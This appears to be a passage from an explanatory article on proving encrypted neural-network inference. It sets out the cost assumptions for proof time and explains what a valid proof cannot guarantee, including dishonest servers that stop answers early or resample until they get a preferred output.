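- A rotation takes as long to prove as a multiplication, since both contain a key switch.
- The server bootstraps twice per ReLU layer, as in the 2021 version of the network, with Lattigo's default settings. The compiler may well have used fewer bootstraps.
- Each layer fits in one ciphertext.
- The products inside the bootstraps and the rest of the proof take no time. Both would add to the total.
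- The two machines are comparable.
- The 25 seconds also apply to ResNet-20's parameters.

The last assumption is the weakest. Cascudo and colleagues timed ordinary multiplications at N = 16,384. If the 25 seconds were also measured in that ring, N = 65,536 would take 16 times as long, because the work in the 2025 system grows with N². That would raise the estimate to about 20 days, though their 2026 packing method should remove most of that.

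Even a tenfold overhead, the lowest that *Laminate* achieved with exact schemes, would slow Bel-0 from 1.7 tokens per second to one token every six seconds on the same processors.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that the committed network produced the answer, but not that the answer is right. If the network misjudges patients with rare diseases, its wrong answers can still have valid proofs. A valid proof also does not rule out the overflows that Kern and colleagues triggered with values outside an approximation interval.

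Solberg includes the rule for ending an answer in the claim being proved, because otherwise every shortened version of a valid answer would also be valid, and a server could save work by stopping early. The client must also see the whole input, including any instructions the company adds before the prompt, or it can't tell which question the model answered. A server can always refuse to answer, and if answers depend on random draws, it could keep refusing until it gets an answer the company prefers. Solberg therefore suggests that clients count refusals.
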